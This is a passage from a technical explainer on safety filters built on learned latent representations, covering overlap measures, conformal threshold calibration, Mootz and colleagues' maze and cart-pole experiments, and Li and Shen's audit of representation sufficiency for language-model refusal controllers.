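| B | 30 | 2 |
| C | 20 | 0 |
| D | 10 | 8 |

Cells B and D contain hazards, so the overlap is (30 + 10)/100, or 40 per cent.

The overlap is also the smallest share of safe transitions that a filter must refuse if it makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard. Such a filter has to refuse every cell that contains a hazard, including all the safe transitions there, which are the ones the overlap counts. A filter that refuses only these cells reaches the minimum.

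The overlap is a strict measure because a cell with one hazard counts the same as a cell with a hundred. If the designer could tolerate the two hazards in cell B, the filter would refuse only 10 per cent of safe transitions, but it would miss 20 per cent of the hazards. The overlap also depends on the size of the cells. It is 100 per cent with a single cell and zero with a separate cell for every transition, so overlaps are comparable only when measured with the same number of cells. The overlap does not limit a trained classifier, which can separate transitions within a cell.

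### Setting a threshold with 598 hazards

A trained filter gives each proposed action a score, with higher scores for greater danger, and refuses the action if the score reaches a threshold τ. Conformal calibration sets τ from n hazards that played no part in training:

k = ⌊ δ(n + 1) ⌋,  τ = the k-th smallest of the n scores

Here δ is the permitted miss rate, and the brackets mean rounding down. With 598 hazards and a miss rate of 2 per cent, 0.02 × 599 is 11.98, so the threshold is the 11th smallest score.

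The reasoning depends only on how the scores rank. If a new hazard comes from the same source as the other 598, its score is equally likely to take any of the 599 ranks. The filter accepts the hazard only if it scores below the 11th-lowest of the others, which means it ranks among the lowest 11. The chance of that is at most 11/599, or 1.8 per cent.

The scores must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Neighbouring frames from one episode are too similar for this, so Mootz and colleagues took a single hazard from each calibration episode. They also fixed the encoder and the score in advance. A miss rate of 2 per cent needs at least 49 hazards, because k would be zero with fewer.

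The 2 per cent is an average over possible calibration sets. With a particular set of 598 independent hazards, the true miss rate will usually be between 0.9 and 3.1 per cent. The 2 per cent is also an average over all kinds of hazard, so a filter can meet it while missing most examples of a rare kind.

The bound does not limit how many safe actions the filter refuses. A filter that scored actions at random would satisfy it by refusing about 98 per cent of all actions, safe or not. Kim and colleagues' rice experiment shows a smaller version of this effect. They calibrated both filters on 50 spills with a permitted miss rate of 12 per cent, which set each filter's threshold at the sixth smallest predicted probability of a spill. The threshold was 0.24 with the touch sensor and 0.02 without it. Both filters then let a full bottle spill in 14 per cent of trials. When the bottle was empty and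 pouring was harmless, the filter with the touch sensor allowed pouring in 60 per cent of trials and the camera-only filter in 18 per cent.

### Three places to use the safety labels

Mootz and colleagues used both overlap and calibration to compare three ways of training a latent safety filter. In their simulation, a planner pushes a ball through a U-shaped maze to a goal. Each episode places a block at random in one of seven positions. The encoders receive camera images and the ball's position and velocity, but only the images show the block. Each action is a series of five pushes. If the filter rejects an action, it brakes the ball. A hazard here is an action that brings the ball into contact with the block or a wall, either before the five pushes are over or as the ball then brakes.

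The data were 3,000 episodes of random actions. Mootz and colleagues used 1,600 for training, 400 for choosing settings, 600 for calibration and 400 for testing. The three designs use the safety labels in different places:

- **On top of the world model.** The world model learns to predict its next latent state without safety labels. A classifier then learns the labels from that latent state.
- **Inside the world model's loss.** The same model also has to predict the label during training, much as in latent shielding.
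- **In a separate encoder.** The world model stays unchanged, and a second encoder, trained only for safety, supplies the filter's latent state.

Mootz and colleagues trained the same small classifier on the finished latent states for all three and calibrated it to a miss rate of 2 per cent. They measured overlap using 100 groups of latent states and nine groups of actions.

They also built 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the position of the block. In each pair, the same action is safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. A filter separates a pair if it accepts the action where it is safe and rejects it where it is hazardous.

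| Measure | On top | Inside the loss | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Scene pairs that share a cell | 100% | 98% | 9% |
| Scene pairs the filter separates | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |

In the scene pairs, moving the block changed the world model's latent state by only about a hundred-thousandth of the typical distance between different scenes. The model's filter therefore made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, refusing both in 484 pairs and accepting both in 116. The block was plainly visible in the images, so the encoder had left it out of the latent state.

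All three filters met the 2 per cent target to within sampling error, including the one that could not detect the block. Most hazards involve only the walls, and that filter could use the ball's position to avoid them. For hazards caused by the block, its miss rate was more than seven times the target.

In the next test, the same planner ran with each filter in 150 episodes, 109 of which had a reachable goal. The table gives goals reached and unfinished episodes as shares of those 109, and contacts as shares of all 150. The full-state filter reads the block's position from the simulator.

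| Filter | Goals reached | Unfinished | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| Full state | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
| On top | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Inside the loss | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter, and the share of episodes ending in a contact fell from 48 to 7 per cent. The other two filters prevented slightly more contacts, but mostly by stopping the ball.

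### How far the comparison can be trusted

The finding that this world model dropped the block from its representation is solid, because the scene pairs don't depend on the choice of cells or on how well a classifier performs. A separate encoder is less certain to be the best design in general, because the experiment covers one maze and one type of world model, with a single training run for each of the two models.

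The designs also differ in architecture and latent size. Both world models use a transformer and a latent state of 192 numbers, while the separate encoder is a convolutional network with a latent state of 20 numbers, four of which are the ball's position and velocity. Grouping similar latent states is harder when most of the numbers are unrelated to safety, so size alone could account for part of the difference in overlap. The ranking stayed the same with 200 groups instead of 100, with overlaps of about 0.85, 0.80 and 0.37.

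Mootz and colleagues tried only one weight for the label error in the training loss, which may not have been a fair test of this method. A higher weight might have made the encoder keep the block, but perhaps also made the predictions that the planner needs less accurate.

The advantage also depends on how strict the filter has to be. At a permitted miss rate of 0.2 per cent, the separate encoder's filter blocked 28 per cent of safe actions, while the other two blocked about 65 per cent. At a permitted miss rate of 20 per cent, all three blocked about 4 per cent.

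In the planner test, the separate encoder had the most wall contacts of the three designs, 6 per cent against 1 per cent or less for the other two. Its filter also used a different classifier in this test, trained together with the encoder. The hazards used for calibration came from random actions, whereas the planner chooses actions to reach a goal. The 2 per cent guarantee therefore doesn't cover the planner's proposals, which could include more of the hazards that the filter tends to miss.

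In one of the reference results, the same small classifier refused 26 per cent of safe actions when given the full state, more than the 16 per cent it refused with the separate encoder. The full state contains everything needed to predict a contact in this simulator, so all the refusals with the full state must come from the classifier. Refusal rates therefore depend on how easily a classifier can use a representation as well as on what the representation contains.

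### Separating missing information from a poor rule

Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, propose an audit that separates these causes. It compares the average loss of four rules:

1. the best rule that uses the full state
2. the best possible rule that uses only the representation
3. the best rule of the type the designer allows, such as a linear one
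4. the rule that training actually produced

The drop in performance from 1 to 2 comes from missing information, and no change to the rule can remove it. The drop from 2 to 3 comes from restricting the rule, and the drop from 3 to 4 comes from imperfect training.

If the representation has a limited number of values, the second rule is easy to compute. For each value, the program averages the loss of each available action over the states that share that value, then picks the action with the lowest average. In the four-cell example, suppose refusing a safe transition has a loss of 1 and accepting a hazard has a loss of 10. In cell B, accepting everything gives a total loss of 20 and refusing everything gives 30, so the best rule accepts. In cell D, accepting everything gives 80 and refusing everything gives 10, so it refuses. The total loss is 30 over 110 transitions, or 0.27 per transition,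 while a rule with full information would have zero loss.

If the penalty for a missed hazard is above 15, the best rule also refuses cell B, and the share of safe transitions it refuses then equals the overlap. The audit is therefore more flexible than the overlap, but the designer has to set this penalty.

Li and Shen applied the audit to controllers that decide whether a language model should help with a request, ask for clarification or refuse. The controller sees only whether a few selected features of the model's internal activations are on or off. In one test with 16 features of a Qwen model, the loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.34 with the full state and 0.47 with the trained rule. Information missing from the features accounted for 0.060 of the difference, restrictions on the rule for 0.047 and imperfect training for 0.022. A less restricted rule and better training could therefore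 have removed more than half of the excess loss without changing the features.

In the main test, two people rated the responses of another model, SmolLM2, to 96 requests from policy areas that the researchers had not used to select the features. The controller received two features and the text of the applicable policy. On the recorded responses and ratings, even the best possible rule using these inputs had a loss 0.117 higher than a rule with the full state, or 0.108 higher with a second set of features. Adding features often reduced the gap to zero, but this may only mean that each request had its own code, just as the overlap disappears when every transition has its own cell.

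The audit also shows that testing states in pairs can miss conflicts. For example, three states could have the same representation, with asking and helping acceptable in the first, asking and refusing in the second, and refusing and helping in the third. Any two of these states share an acceptable action, but no action is acceptable in all three. Li and Shen constructed this case and could not confirm a natural example. They also prove that the smallest conflicting group never has more states than there are actions. A safety filter that can only accept or refuse a given proposed action has two options, so testing pairs of scenes is enough to reveal its conflicts for that action.

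### When a guarantee in the latent space holds in the real system

Besides testing, some designers prove that an agent stays in the safe part of its latent space. The proof is about the latent model and applies to the real system only under further conditions.

Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, worked out the margin needed for errors in the latent model. Let B be a barrier function that is positive in the safe region and, according to the model, falls no faster than αB. Let γ be the largest error in the model's predicted rate of change of the latent state, and L the steepest slope of B. The guarantee carries over if every latent state with

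B(z) ≥ −Lγ/α

is one that no unsafe state can produce. At the edge of this region, the model has B rising at a rate of at least Lγ. The error can reduce that rate by at most Lγ, so B can't fall any further.

In an example from Lutkus and colleagues, two vehicles must stay 4.5 units apart. With α = 2, L = 1 and an unmodelled disturbance of up to 1, the margin is 0.5, so the barrier has to enforce a distance of 5. In simulation, the controlled vehicle reached its goal without coming too close to the other, even though the disturbance always pushed them toward each other. Lutkus and colleagues chose the encoder by hand, and it preserved the vehicles' relative position, which was what safety depended on.

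A learned encoder may not do this. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, add a second margin for states that the encoder cannot distinguish. Let M(x) be the true safety margin, which is negative in an unsafe state, and let D be the most that M can fall below a chosen reference state among reachable states with the same latent state. If the barrier never overstates M at the reference states, then

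M(x) ≥ −( Lγ/α + D )

The designer has to build both margins into the barrier and check that the barrier condition still holds.

D is finite if the part of the state hidden from the latent representation settles down by itself. If the hidden part instead grows without bound, has no effect on the latent state, and keeps reducing safety, no barrier on the latent state can guarantee safety. For linear systems whose hidden parts either shrink or grow, the designer can check whether D is finite before training a policy.

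A cart balancing a pole illustrates such a failure. The encoder keeps only the pole's angle and angular speed, but safety depends on the cart staying on its track. In two runs with identical latent states throughout, one cart left the track after 1.8 seconds and the other left at the opposite end after 9.0 seconds. The latent model was exact, so its prediction error was zero. Cao and Bansal's filter becomes more cautious when predicted and observed latent states differ, but here they would never differ.

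Mootz and colleagues then trained 60 encoders for this cart, half of them with an extra loss that made the cart's position readable from the latent state. Both groups imitated the expert controller equally well. The model error was, if anything, larger with the extra loss, averaging 1.29 compared with 0.96 without it. The estimated values of D did not overlap between the groups, and their median was 0.03 with the extra loss and 0.80 without it. With α = 4, the two margins left some region that the bound could cover for 29 of the 30 encoders trained with the extra loss. They left no such region for any of the 29 encoders trained without it that kept the cart on its track. With α = 1, they left one for only 3 of the encoders trained with the extra loss.

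These estimates come from samples, so they don't certify any of the encoders. They also required the true state of the cart, which a designer working from camera images usually lacks. The main practical advantage of the overlap is that it uses labelled transitions, which are easier to obtain.

### A test procedure

Many researchers check a representation by plotting the latent states in two dimensions and looking for separate clusters. They often use t-SNE, which arranges points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that data with almost no separation can produce a perfectly clustered plot, because adding the same amount to every squared distance leaves the plot unchanged. For example, suppose the squared distance is 1 between points in the same group and 9 between points in different groups. Adding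 1,000 makes these values 1,001 and 1,009. The distances now differ by only 0.4 per cent, but t-SNE can draw the same plot.

Bergam and colleagues also found that distant outliers often end up inside a cluster, which could hide a rare kind of hazard. An untidy plot is weak evidence too, because adding a single point can destroy visible clusters. The following tests, in this order, are more informative:

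1. **Label outcomes.** Label each recorded transition by what happens when the backup policy takes over after the action. Split the data by whole episodes into training, calibration and test sets.
2. **Move only the hazard.** Create pairs of scenes that differ in one hazard, and check whether the latent state changes enough for a classifier to separate them. If it doesn't, train a network on the raw observations. If that network succeeds, the encoder dropped the information. If it fails as well, try a longer history or another sensor.
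3. **Test predictions.** Run the world model forward from held-out recordings and compare predicted violations with real ones. Report the errors for safe and unsafe outcomes separately, since a single accuracy figure can hide a failure to predict the rarer outcome.
4. **Measure the overlap.** Use the same data and number of cells for every encoder, then repeat with larger and smaller cells. If the ranking changes, the overlap isn't a sound basis for choosing between them.
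5. **Calibrate the filter.** Report the share of safe actions it refuses, and its misses for each kind of hazard. To limit the miss rate for every kind, calibrate on each one separately and use the lowest threshold. At 2 per cent, this takes at least 49 independent examples of each kind.
6. **Run the whole agent.** Count violations, completed tasks and unfinished episodes. Even 150 episodes without a violation are compatible with a true rate of about 2 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. In a simulator, record the actions that the policy proposes, including those the filter refuses, and simulate what each would have done. Recalibrate on the hazards among them, and repeat this whenever the policy or the encoder changes.
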